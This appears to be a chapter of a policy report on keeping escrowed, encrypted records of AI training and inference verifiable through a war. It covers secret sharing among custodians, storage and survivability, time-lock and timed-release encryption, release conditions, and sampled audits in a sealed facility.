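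A compromise is to make the recorded state's consent useful but not necessary. The dealer could create nine shares with a threshold of five, giving two to the recorded state and one to each of seven custodians. If the state agrees to an opening, any three custodians are enough, and the chance of failure is about 0.5 per cent. If it refuses, the inspecting state needs five of the seven, and the chance of failure is 14.8 per cent. A thief who stole the state's two shares would still need three more, though someone able to steal those shares could probably steal the records themselves.

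This arrangement gives an innocent state an easy way to cooperate. If the recorded state refuses, that inconveniences its rival, but the records can still be opened. This works only if the recorded state has little influence over the seven custodians. If three of them also refused, the remaining four would not meet the threshold.

### Coercing the people who hold the shares

A government that wants to open the records has to coerce several custodians, and pressure will affect each one differently. It could, for example, sanction their staff. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which barred American banks and technology companies from serving them. A court employee can keep working under sanctions, but somebody whose only task is to keep a card in a safe may decide the job isn't worth losing a bank account.

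A custodian's own courts may also lawfully order it to surrender what it holds. In 2013 an American court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email company, to surrender the private key that protected all its customers' connections. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, and forbade him to tell his customers. He handed over the key and closed the company. A custodian of AI records would need immunity from such orders under its own country's law, and should be free to tell the other custodians as soon as it receives one.

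Keeping the custodians' identities secret would protect them mainly from criminals and third countries. Both belligerents must approve the custodians, so the two intelligence services most likely to threaten them would already know who they were. Secrecy would also add a risk of loss, since a dead custodian's family might throw away a card they didn't recognise. IANA instead publishes the names and nationalities of the people who hold its key shares, so outsiders can judge whether they are independent and may notice if one disappears.

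It would be better to name the institutions publicly and divide each one's key share again among its own staff. If using the share required any two of three employees in different cities, a kidnapper who seized one of them still couldn't use it. A government could order all three to cooperate, so this protects against gangs and spies more than against the employees' own government.

An occupying army is harder to resist. The staff could destroy their share before the soldiers arrived. If any four of the seven shares can open the archive, it would survive the loss of up to three, and the remaining custodians could later restore the missing shares. But if several custodians' countries were being overrun at once and the custodians could not reach each other, each might destroy its share believing the others were safe. The agreement should therefore set in advance the order in which custodians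 may destroy their shares. For example, it could let three named custodians act on their own judgement and require the other four to obtain confirmation first.

Banks give some staff a duress code, which appears to work normally while raising an alarm. A custodian under threat could similarly hand over a false share, but the public numbers that let custodians check one another's shares would also let a kidnapper check this one. The custodians could keep those numbers secret, but that would make it harder to identify a custodian who submitted a false share at a legitimate opening. A device that erases itself after a few wrong PINs avoids this difficulty, but it also gives a saboteur an easy way to destroy the share, which may be what happened in Basel.

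The most useful rule against duress is to require regular check-ins. If a custodian reports a threat or fails to respond on time, the others immediately refresh their shares and exclude that custodian. Its old share is then useless to the coercer unless he already has enough other old shares. The rule requires working communications between at least a threshold of custodians, and it fails if the enemy coerces that many in the same week. A treaty declaring wartime releases void would not stop a stolen share from working.

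### Tracing a custodian who sells its share

Coercion usually becomes known eventually, but a custodian's sale of its share may not. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises online for shares of somebody's secret, pays each holder generously, and offers a cryptographic method meant to keep the sellers from being caught. With ordinary secret sharing, the owner may have no way to find out who sold. The paper introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021 to give the owner evidence against the sellers.

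The sellers can avoid revealing their shares by hiding them in what researchers call a reconstruction box, a program or device that outputs the secret when someone enters enough additional shares. An investigator who obtains the box cannot look inside, but can enter different numbers and study the results.

The earlier example, in which three of five custodians must agree and the secret is 42, shows how this can identify the sellers. Suppose the box contains the shares of custodians 1 and 3 and needs one more. Custodian 5 enters its real share, 58, and the box returns 42. It then enters 59. Adding 1 to the share changes the result by custodian 5's weight in the interpolation formula, which depends on whose shares are already in the box. With custodians 1 and 3 the weight is 61, so the box returns 42 + 61 = 103, or 6 modulo 97. If custodians 1 and 2 had been the sellers, the weight would have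 been 81 and the box would have returned 26. Two of the six possible pairs (1 and 4, and 2 and 3) give the same result as each other, so the investigator would sometimes need a second test with a different custodian's number.

A real scheme must also handle boxes that give wrong answers on purpose and dealers who frame innocent custodians. The dealer in this example knows every share, so it could build a box itself to incriminate a custodian. Boneh, Partap and Rotem proposed more efficient schemes in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). According to *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025), by Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, those schemes assume that the shares are valid and the shareholders honest. Baghery and colleagues added checks against a dishonest dealer or shareholder. An AI archive would need those checks, because its dealer may be a state with something to hide.

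Tracing works only when the number of sellers is below the threshold. If four custodians in a four-of-seven scheme collude, they can rebuild the key and sell it instead of their shares. The key is the same whichever four rebuild it, so it does not reveal who they were. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which extends the idea to secrets stored in quantum systems, excludes such groups from its analysis for this reason. Traceable sharing therefore does not help in the most serious case, when the enemy has bought enough shares to read the records.

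It also requires somebody to get hold of the box. An online buyer might let strangers test it, but an intelligence service would keep it in a guarded building and never mention it. A defector or a counterspy might offer the best chance of finding it in time. The custodians could then refresh their shares without including the sellers, which would make the box useless.

Punishment is uncertain too. A bank or a technician caught selling a share could face prosecution and ruin, so tracing may deter them. A state could claim that spies had stolen its share, and the box would produce the same output whether the share was sold or stolen. A great power that bought a share could also protect the seller from most of the consequences. Traceable sharing would be most useful against employees and private companies. Two governments that adopted it would still have to choose custodians whose interests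 made collusion unlikely.

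## Where would the encrypted records be kept, and could they survive a war?

The encrypted records are harder to protect than the key because they are much larger. The key fits on a card, but the records may fill thousands of disks, which need a building, electricity and staff. If a missile destroys the only copy of the records, four of the seven custodians can still rebuild the key, but it will be useless.

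### How much would an archive have to hold?

Cankaya and colleagues, whose devices would hash the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, estimated how much of that traffic a state would have to store. They assumed 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for outside customers. Each token is sent in a wrapper of about 200 characters, so the data centre sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Storing a year's traffic would take 45,000 hard disks of 28 terabytes each. At early 2026 prices, these would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

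They call this a pessimistic upper bound, because almost all of the volume is the same wrapper repeated for every token. Without the wrapper, each token needs about three bytes and a year's output takes 19 petabytes. The estimate leaves out customers' prompts as negligible beside the wrappers, but they would then be a large part of the total.

An archive could also keep only a sample of the records. The same researchers calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would give a 96 per cent chance of catching a state that had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were in total. As with test openings, the sample would have to be chosen after the state had published the hashes.

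These figures cover only the answers that finished models send to customers. Training leaves different records, and the estimates of their size here rest on rough assumptions. If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, storing the finished model takes about two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 14 bytes per parameter, because it also contains running averages that guide the next adjustments.

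| Material | Volume |
|---|---|
| Activity logs of 100,000 chips, 100 bytes per chip per minute | 5 terabytes a year |
| One finished model | 2 terabytes |
| Training text for one model, 30 trillion tokens | 120 terabytes |
| Daily checkpoints from a 100-day training run | 1.4 petabytes |
| Customer traffic, tokens only | 19 petabytes a year |
| Customer traffic as sent | 1,260 petabytes a year |

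The logs would fit on a single disk. A 100-petabyte archive could hold the daily checkpoints of about 70 large training runs, so it would probably be big enough for any agreement that did not require storing full traffic.

### Copies, pieces and shares

Two states could store 100 petabytes with seven custodians in three ways. The costs below cover only the disks, at the price Cankaya and colleagues used.

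| Method | Each custodian stores | Total | Survives the loss of | Disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies of the ciphertext | 100 PB | 700 PB | any six | €12.5 million |
| Erasure coding, four pieces needed | 25 PB | 175 PB | any three | €3.1 million |
| Secret sharing of the data, four shares needed | 100 PB | 700 PB | any three | €12.5 million |

Erasure coding can cut a file into four pieces and add three redundant ones, so that any four of the seven restore the whole file. With one piece at each of seven custodians, the file takes 175 petabytes and survives the loss of any three custodians, while two full copies take 200 petabytes and survive the loss of only one.

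Erasure coding uses nearly the same mathematics as Shamir's scheme for splitting a key. In the earlier curve, 42 + 17x + 5x², only the 42 was secret and the other two numbers were random, whereas in erasure coding all three are data. A file consisting of 42, 17 and 5 gives five pieces, 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58, each a third of the size of the file, and any three of them restore it. But the pieces no longer reliably hide the data, because someone who holds two of them and correctly guesses the file's first number can work out its other two numbers.

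Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) removed this weakness by having the dealer first encrypt the records with a random key. The dealer then cuts the ciphertext into coded pieces, splits the key with Shamir's scheme, and gives each custodian one piece and one key share. In Krawczyk's example, five servers hold a confidential database that any three of them can open. Splitting the database itself would increase the storage needed by 400 per cent, while his method increases it by about 66 per cent.

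In his proof of secrecy, three custodians in a four-of-seven scheme hold three pieces of ciphertext, from which they can learn no more than they could from the whole ciphertext. They can learn nothing about the key from their three key shares. If they could learn something about the records anyway, they could use the same method to break the cipher. The scheme is therefore exactly as secret as the cipher.

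A custodian could return a damaged piece and spoil the restored file. Krawczyk's remedy uses fingerprints or signatures to identify altered pieces, and it works as long as enough honest custodians remain. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, the file can still be restored if up to three return damaged pieces.

In Krawczyk's scheme, anyone who captures four custodians gets both the ciphertext and the key. The two states could instead give the pieces of the ciphertext to one group of seven and the key shares to another. With the chances used earlier (0.2 that a custodian fails and 0.1 that it is compromised), a second group would cut the chance of a wrongful opening from 0.27 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent. It would double the chance of losing the records, from 3.3 to 6.6 per cent, because the archive would depend on both groups. A second group could be worthwhile for checkpoints,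 but finding fourteen acceptable custodians would be difficult.

### Keeping the records secret for decades

A cipher can fail within the lifetime of an archive. *POTSHARDS* (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of DES, the older cipher that Denning compared with Skipjack. Experts considered DES secure in 1976 but could break it in less than a day by 1999.

Quantum computers are a greater threat to the public-key encryption that locks the file keys than to the ordinary cipher that encrypts the records. That cipher should be safe with a 256-bit key, because the best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps. Post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers, would protect new deposits but not files that an enemy copied while an older method still locked their keys. Cryptographers have also had less time to look for flaws in post-quantum methods.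 As an extra precaution, the state could encrypt each record twice, using one cipher chosen by each side and two independent keys.

When a cipher begins to look weak, custodians can re-encrypt the files. They must add the new layer on top of the old one, since removing the old layer first would expose the records. Storer and colleagues warn that each file then needs a growing list of keys and becomes unreadable if one of them is lost. Re-encryption is also slow, taking nearly four months for 100 petabytes at 10 gigabytes a second. Like replacing a key, it does not protect copies that have already been stolen, because they still have only their original layer.

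POTSHARDS, a prototype archive that Storer and colleagues built, avoids the problem by splitting the data themselves into shares instead of encrypting them. It spreads the shares among independent archives, which gives the records the same lasting protection that Shamir's scheme gives a key. The prototype lost no data when an entire archive failed, and it could restore a user's files from the shares without an outside index or key.

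Splitting data among n archives in this way multiplies the storage by n, as Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in a longer paper on the system. Their prototype processed only 4 to 6 megabytes a second, a rate at which 100 petabytes would take more than 600 years, although many faster machines could divide the work. But Storer and colleagues also point out that scattering pieces of ciphertext, as Krawczyk does, gives no extra protection once the cipher fails. In many erasure codes, some pieces are stretches of the ciphertext, so a thief who could break the cipher might read a quarter of the records from one piece.

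Data shares need refreshing just as key shares do, and *ELSA* (2018), a design for storing large datasets, provides for it. Custodians exchange only a few kilobytes to refresh a key, but to refresh 100 petabytes of data, each of the seven would send 100 petabytes to each of the other six, or 4,200 petabytes altogether. Those messages must be as secret as the shares, since an enemy who recorded them under ordinary encryption could again wait for the cipher to fail. *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (2026) examines links that use quantum physics to keep such messages secret, though couriers carrying disks would be simpler.

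Two governments could split the data itself into shares only for the small files that would do the most harm if exposed. If a finished model were split among seven custodians, each share would take 2 terabytes, which fits on one disk. Training data might be worth splitting too, because any medical files or classified intelligence in it could still be damaging in twenty years, when a model from 2026 will probably be obsolete.

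Evidence that a record is genuine also becomes less reliable over time, because hash functions and digital signatures weaken. *PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2017) combines data sharing with commitments and timestamps that custodians can renew. Renewal works better for this evidence than for encryption. If custodians add a new timestamp while the old one is still impossible to forge, they can prove that the record existed before forgery became possible, even if the old timestamp is later broken.

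### Data centres as targets

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close to a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each region into at least three zones so the others can take over if one fails. But the zones of a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), and the war affected more than one. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline.

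On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand" (Reuters, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Most customers in Bahrain lost little because they had moved to other regions before April, as AWS advised after the first attack.

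In retaliation for an American and Israeli campaign, Iran struck Gulf states that host American bases. Its Revolutionary Guard said it chose Amazon's Bahrain site because of the company's ties to American military operations, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. A neutral custodian that rented space from an American or Chinese cloud company could therefore be exposed to an attack that it would not attract in its own building.

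An archive would be easier to protect than these data centres, which are huge and hard to hide. A custodian's 25 petabytes would fit on about 900 disks, which would fill a few cabinets in a basement or an old mine and need far less power and cooling than a data centre full of AI chips. Reuters reported that the Emirates were considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant sites for a major AI project. An archive would be much cheaper to bury than that project. Above all, the custodians should be in different parts of the world, so that one war is unlikely to reach four of them.

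Ukraine showed in 2022 that a government can get its data out in time. About a week before the Russian invasion, its parliament allowed state bodies to store data abroad. A Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war, but copies already existed elsewhere. Within months, AWS had moved more than 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data out of the country, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices.

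Governments at peace can neglect backups. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which officials had not backed up because the system held too much data. An AI archive would be more than a hundred times larger, so its designers should pay for backup copies at the start.

War also damages the cables between archives. In February 2024, three undersea cables in the Red Sea failed, probably because a cargo ship hit by the Houthis dragged its anchor across them. That November, two cables in the Baltic broke within about a day, and Swedish investigators could not establish whether a Chinese ship had cut one on purpose. A broken cable delays new deposits but doesn't destroy records already in the archive.

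### Worn-out disks and bankrupt custodians

Disks fail even in peacetime. If 1.5 per cent of them fail each year, a custodian with 900 would lose 13 or 14 a year. No records would be lost if staff replaced the disks promptly and restored their contents from spare pieces on other disks. If the staff fled and left the archive untouched for ten years, about 14 per cent of the disks would fail at that rate, and probably more because old disks fail faster. Magnetic tape lasts longer without power, perhaps 30 years in good conditions, but newer tape drives often cannot read old cartridges, so each custodian would need to store working drives with its tapes.

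Photographic film may last for centuries. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on 186 reels of film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. At that density, one custodian's 25 petabytes would take more than 220,000 reels, so film would suit hashes and activity logs but not checkpoints.

A company that holds records can also go bankrupt. In September 2013 Nirvanix, an American storage company, gave its customers about two weeks to remove their data. Moving 25 petabytes in that time would take a connection running nonstop at 165 gigabits a second. The agreement should state that the custodian does not own the disks, so that its creditors cannot seize them and someone can collect them instead of transferring the data.

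If a custodian loses its piece, the others can rebuild it, but they have to bring four pieces together, so whoever does the work briefly holds the entire ciphertext. Gathering those 100 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take two and a half years, and couriers would again be quicker.

### The seed vault on Svalbard

The best precedent for a remote duplicate that survived a war is a collection of seeds from Syria. Since 2008 Norway has run a vault inside a frozen mountain on Svalbard, where gene banks from around the world keep spare samples. One depositor, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), had a gene bank near Aleppo with about 150,000 samples of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops. It had sent duplicates of most of them to Svalbard by the time the civil war cut off its access to the building.

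In 2015 ICARDA made the vault's first withdrawal, of about 38,000 samples. Its scientists grew them in Morocco and Lebanon, built up new collections and began returning fresh seed to Svalbard in 2017. The duplicate worked because it was thousands of kilometres from the fighting and ICARDA had sent it early.

In 2016 meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel of the Svalbard seed vault, though it froze before reaching the seeds, and Norway later rebuilt the tunnel. The builders had relied on permafrost to keep the mountain frozen, and people planning an archive meant to last for decades could just as easily misjudge its site.

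The vault's rules resemble an escrow in that boxes remain sealed and Norway does not own their contents. But only the depositor may take the boxes out, and no enemy of ICARDA wanted to inspect its seeds or stop ICARDA from retrieving them. The vault is good evidence that a distant duplicate can outlast a war, but it offers none about whether the custodian would release a deposit against the depositor's wishes.

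### Deposits during the war

Most of ICARDA's collection existed before the war, whereas an AI archive would also need records made during a war. The smallest of these are activity logs. Sending five terabytes of them a year requires an average of 1.3 megabits a second, which a satellite link can carry. Sending one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day requires about 1.3 gigabits a second, or 2.3 gigabits after erasure coding. A fibre line could carry that, but someone could cut it.

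Larger records could travel on disks. A neutral country's embassy could collect them and send them out in its diplomatic bag, which the host government is not allowed to open or detain. The enemy would have some reason to let the courier through, since it would want to read the disks after the war, but it would have to trust the neutral country not to carry anything else.

It would be sensible to publish a hash of each day's records immediately and send the records themselves every month. A hash is only 32 bytes and could be sent by radio. A strike on the data centre would then destroy at most a month of records, but their contents would remain in doubt because they couldn't be recovered from the hashes.

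Deposits can also help an enemy, because a sudden increase in their size might reveal that a large training run had begun. The state could hide this by sending the same amount of data every month, filling any unused space with random data before encryption. That would take more disks, but it would also make a missing deposit easier to notice.

A missing deposit is stronger evidence of cheating when an honest state would be less likely to miss one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the inspecting state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheating state would skip a deposit 60 per cent of the time. If the war is so destructive that an honest state would miss a deposit 30 per cent of the time, a missing deposit raises the estimated chance of cheating only to 33 per cent. If having a cable, a satellite link and a neutral courier cut the honest state's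 rate to 5 per cent, a missing deposit would raise the estimate to 75 per cent. Extra routes out of the country therefore make missing deposits less likely and also make them stronger evidence of cheating.

The inspecting state can also work out the largest training run that could fit in a gap in the records. If 100,000 chips go unrecorded for 30 days and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they can complete about 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. A three-day gap would allow only a tenth as many. These limits hold only if the inspecting state knows how many chips its rival has, and its last count would become less reliable every month during a long war.

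## Who decides when the records are opened, and how much is shown?

An archive that survives the war is useful only if the custodians eventually open it. The agreement has to name the event that obliges them to do so, and both governments have to accept that condition before either knows how the war will end.

### Five release conditions

The two governments could set a date, wait for a peace treaty, let either side request an opening, leave the decision to a tribunal, or leave it to the custodians. If any four of seven custodians can open the records, the choices compare as follows:

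| Condition | Who can block it | Who can force it early | If the war never formally ends | If the recorded state collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Four custodians who disobey | Four custodians who disobey | Records open on the date, even during fighting | Records still open |
| Peace treaty | Either state, by not signing | A victor that dictates terms | Records stay shut | Nobody may have authority to sign |
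| Request by either side | Neither state | The inspecting state, at any time | Either state can still ask | The inspecting state can still ask |
| Finding by a tribunal | A state that stops it from meeting | A majority of the judges | Judges can find that fighting has stopped | Judges can proceed without it |
| Vote of custodians | Any four | Any four | Custodians use their judgement | Custodians use their judgement |

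If the records are opened only when a peace treaty is signed, they could stay sealed indefinitely, because many wars end without one. The fighting in Korea stopped with an armistice in 1953, and no peace treaty has followed. Russia and Japan never signed one after the Second World War. A state that had cheated would have an extra reason not to sign, so this condition could also make peace harder to reach.

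A right to request an opening at any time would let the inspecting state read its enemy's records during the war, and no government would deposit a checkpoint on those terms. The right is more reasonable once the fighting has stopped. Both sides should have it, because a state that kept the agreement may want to prove it.

If the records open on a fixed date, nobody has to decide when to open them, but the date may come during the war. A fixed date works better if each record has its own. If logs opened five years after the state made them and checkpoints after fifteen, an enemy in a very long war would get only old material.

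A tribunal could decide whether the fighting had stopped. The best precedent is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments created in 1981 after breaking off relations. It has three Iranian judges, three American judges and three from other countries. It survived an assault by two Iranian judges on a Swedish colleague in 1984 and has settled thousands of claims. But it was still sitting more than forty years after it was created, so a tribunal for AI records would need a deadline.

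If the custodians decide for themselves when to open the records, each becomes a more attractive target for threats and bribes. But they cannot avoid the decision entirely, because nobody can make them use their key shares.

States can also break up. The Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in July 1991 and dissolved that December, so a further protocol was needed to make Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties in its place. If a state with advanced AI broke up, its successors and rivals might urgently need to know which models existed, so the agreement should treat a breakup as a reason to open the records.

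The most workable rule would probably let either state request an opening once the tribunal had found that the fighting had stopped for 180 days. If the tribunal did not answer within 90 days, the custodians would decide. Each record would open on its own date in any case.

### Puzzles that take years to solve

Judges and custodians can be bribed, so cryptographers have looked for ways to do without them. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed locking a message behind a calculation that a computer can do only one step at a time. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time dividing by a large number n and keeping the remainder.

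With n = 253, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The third result is 3 because 16² = 256 = 253 + 3. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. To lock the key 42, the puzzle's creator adds 71 and publishes the sum, 113. Anyone who completes the ten squarings can subtract 71 and recover the key.

The creator has a shortcut because she knows that 253 = 11 × 23. Powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every 10 × 22 = 220 steps, so she can reduce the exponent modulo 220. A million squarings raise 2 to the power 2^1,000,000, which she can reduce to 2^56, or 163 modulo 253. When n is hundreds of digits long, the solver can't practically factor it on an ordinary computer and has to do every squaring. With a large quantum computer, the solver could find the factors and use the same shortcut.

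In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the anniversary of a computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he meant it to last 35 years. Solving it required roughly 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. Rivest reported in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019) that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing. A team using chips configured for the task finished on 10 May after two months.

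Fabrot's computer therefore averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, and the second team's chips about 15 million. Rivest and colleagues had expected consumer hardware to be at most a few times slower than what intelligence agencies could use. If specialized chips are twenty times as fast, a puzzle meant to protect a checkpoint for twenty years might last only one. Delayed key escrow, which some cryptographers proposed in the 1990s, has a similar weakness.

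Solving a puzzle also requires keeping a computer running the whole time. If someone starts a ten-year puzzle five years after it was created, they will solve it about fifteen years after its creation. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might suit delays of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents where the timing had to be precise. For an AI archive, a puzzle could be a fallback for the least sensitive logs. The inspecting state could start solving it on the day of the deposit, and would eventually be able to read the logs even if every custodian refused to release them.

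### A network that publishes keys on schedule

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs a network called drand that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler showed in *tlock* how to use it for timed encryption. The members hold shares of a key that nobody has ever seen whole. In each round, enough of them sign the round's number to produce a combined signature, which also decrypts any file encrypted for that round.

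One of the networks completes a round every three seconds, so a file set to open in ten years needs the signature from about 105 million rounds later. The person encrypting it needs only the network's public key and the round number. The members don't need to know that the file exists, so they can't single out one country's records and refuse to open them. Once the signature is public, anyone with the file can decrypt it, unless the depositor first encrypted it with the inspecting state's public key.

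This method still depends on custodians, and Gailly and colleagues describe the network as a "decentralised key holder". drand's *Timelock Encryption* warns that enough dishonest members to meet the threshold could work out every future key and open the files early. The method also does not resist quantum computers. If the League closed down, its members would delete their key shares, and files timed for a later date would stay locked.

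The League has already decided to close one network, fastnet. In 2023 it discovered that fastnet, launched that March, did not follow a technical standard, and its members voted to replace it (Romailler, 2023, *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*). They planned to reduce the group running fastnet from 21 nodes to 14, and the threshold from 11 to 8, before switching the network off and deleting their shares. The members didn't know who fastnet's users were, so they couldn't contact them individually. They first planned to close fastnet in December 2023, but drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

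That was reasonable for a public service, but it would have made a ten-year archive unreadable without either depositor having a vote. A software flaw present from June 2024 to February 2025 could also have let one rogue operator obtain the whole group's key, although *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) reports that nobody exploited it on any major installation.

Timed encryption could still set a minimum delay before an archive is opened. If the two states put a timed layer around the custodians' lock, four bribed custodians could not open a record before its date. But the record would be lost if either the timed network or the custodians failed.

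### Smart treaties

*ETHTID* (2021) describes a way to release information through the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. It reports that earlier methods used either puzzles or trusted custodians. Neither a puzzle nor a timed network can detect the end of a war. Some scholars hope that blockchains could enforce treaties automatically.

In *Smart treaties*, Lehmann (2025) tested this idea on an imaginary non-aggression pact. Two nations pay money into a program on a blockchain, and if one attacks, the program gives the victim the aggressor's money. Lehmann compares the program to a ticket machine, which turns a certain input into a certain output. But the program can use only information already on the blockchain, so somebody has to record the attack there.

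Betting markets on whether an attack occurred also need someone to report the truth before they can pay out, so they don't solve this problem. Sensors could report attacks automatically, but they can fail, and whoever runs them becomes the trusted third party. If the third party loses its cryptographic key, it can't report an attack to the program, and a hacker who steals the key can trigger a payment. Lehmann concludes that the treaty still needs a trusted third party and that blockchains offer few advantages over an ordinary escrow.

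His objections apply even more strongly to secret records. Everyone can read a public blockchain, so it cannot store a decryption key. The custodians would have to keep their shares elsewhere and could ignore the program's instructions. People can also change the ledger. In 2016, after a thief took $50 million from a program on Ethereum, the Ethereum community decided to reverse the transactions.

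Lehmann points to two ordinary escrows between hostile governments. In the first, under the Algiers Accords of 1981, Iranian money went into escrow as part of a deal to free American hostages. Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, and its central bank then authorised the release of funds. The hostages' departure was public and hard to dispute, and neither side had to take the other's word for it.

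In 2003 Libya deposited $4.6 billion (in 2024 prices) with a Swiss bank to settle claims over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie. The victims' families were to receive the money in stages as the United Nations and the United States lifted sanctions and other restrictions. The United States did not lift the last restriction before the deadline, and Libya withdrew the remaining money. An AI archive would need the opposite default. If a deadline passed while the parties still disputed whether the condition for opening the records had been met, the custodians should open them rather than return them.

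### Opening a sample in a sealed facility

The inspecting state needs to know whether its rival broke the agreement, but it doesn't need a copy of the rival's model to find out. The custodians can open just a sample of the records, inside a sealed facility that releases only an agreed finding.

As in the peacetime tests, the custodians should choose the sample only after the records are deposited. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes audits of AI companies' training, recommends the same order. The scheme in *Training Witnesses* (2026) calculates the selection from a hash of the committed records, so a developer cannot confine its cheating to the parts nobody will check.

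If the hashes form a Merkle tree, the tree also fixes each record's position (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026). A state asked for March's log therefore can't hand over April's instead.

Sampling could also save storage. In *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking that a scientist trained a model as claimed, the scientist commits to a batch of checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has sampled, and deletes the rest. This would let a state at war send far fewer disks abroad. But Cankaya gives a good reason to keep more. If inspectors can re-examine old records with newer software, a cheat has to guess what that software will detect. Logs are small enough to keep in full, so the two states could limit deletion to checkpoints.

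Reliable custody is still necessary. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme that samples training records, assumes that the developer has kept the evidence and that most members of the checking committee are honest, which are the two assumptions most likely to fail in a war.

### From request to verdict

Suppose a war lasts 1,200 days, and the recorded state deposits a log for each day along with samples of its training data and checkpoints. The agreement limits any training run to 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take the state's 100,000 declared chips about 30 days. After an armistice, the inspecting state asks for the records to be opened. The tribunal finds that there has been no fighting for 180 days, and the custodians enter the request in a register that both states can read.

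The custodians draw 120 of the 1,200 days at random. To hide a forbidden run, the state would have had to falsify about 30 daily logs, and the sample would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a cheat does best by concentrating its falsification in as few places as possible. The size of the run limits how far it can do this. With 200,000 chips, however, the run would take only 15 days, and the chance of sampling a falsified log would fall to about 80 per cent. The inspecting state may therefore add to the sample ten days that it finds suspicious.

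Four custodians send their partial results to the sealed facility, which recovers the file keys for those 130 days and no others. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own computer there. The two computers receive the same records, compare them with the published hashes, repeat some of the computation and check whether it was allowed. If their results match, both states receive the same short message listing the records that failed. A state could still leak one bit of information by deliberately making its computer return a different result, so Cankaya proposes a limit on such mismatches.

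If the facility lacks enough AI chips to repeat whole training runs, it can repeat short stretches and rely on logs for the rest.

Suppose 127 of the 130 days pass, and the archive has no log for one of the others, day 412. If a custodian signed a receipt for that log, the custodians lost it and the recorded state is not to blame. If there is no receipt, the state may supply its own copy, as long as it matches the hash the state published that day. In peacetime, Cankaya would treat a missing record as a failed check. After a war, that would be too harsh for a single missing day, which could hide only a thirtieth of a forbidden run. The custodians can use their receipts to count all the missing days without opening any records. If at least 30 are missing, the state could have completed a forbidden run, and the archive can't show that it didn't.

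The log for day 655 decrypts but does not match its published hash. The custodians' receipts and partial results are in order, so the recorded state must have encrypted the wrong file. The state has 60 days to produce the right file, which the facility then checks instead. If the state fails to produce it, it has broken its duty to deposit true records. That breach does not yet prove a forbidden run, so the custodians also open the records for the 30 days on either side.

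For day 900, the log and a sampled checkpoint match their hashes, but repeating the training produces a different result. The cause could be a false description or a technical fault. *SciCheck* notes that honest training can be reproduced except for small rounding differences. The facility therefore repeats that stretch of training on different hardware and tests the stretches next to it. A large difference that persists is strong evidence that the state did not do the training it described.

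The verdict can be that the facility found no violation, that it found one, or that it could not tell. After a destructive war, "could not tell" may well be the most common verdict. It is more useful if it includes the number of unexplained chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre tries to show that this number is too small for a violation. If eight days of records are missing, 100,000 chips have 19.2 million unexplained hours, which is less than the 72 million a forbidden run needs.

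### When one side has won

A decisive winner could demand that all the records be opened. If its troops occupied the loser's capital, they could seize any records still there, as the Allies seized German government archives in 1945. They could also make the defeated government sign its consent to opening the whole deposit, much as German officials obtained signatures for the Czechoslovak gold. The original agreement should therefore set the limits of disclosure, and custodians should refuse to widen them until several years after the occupation ends.

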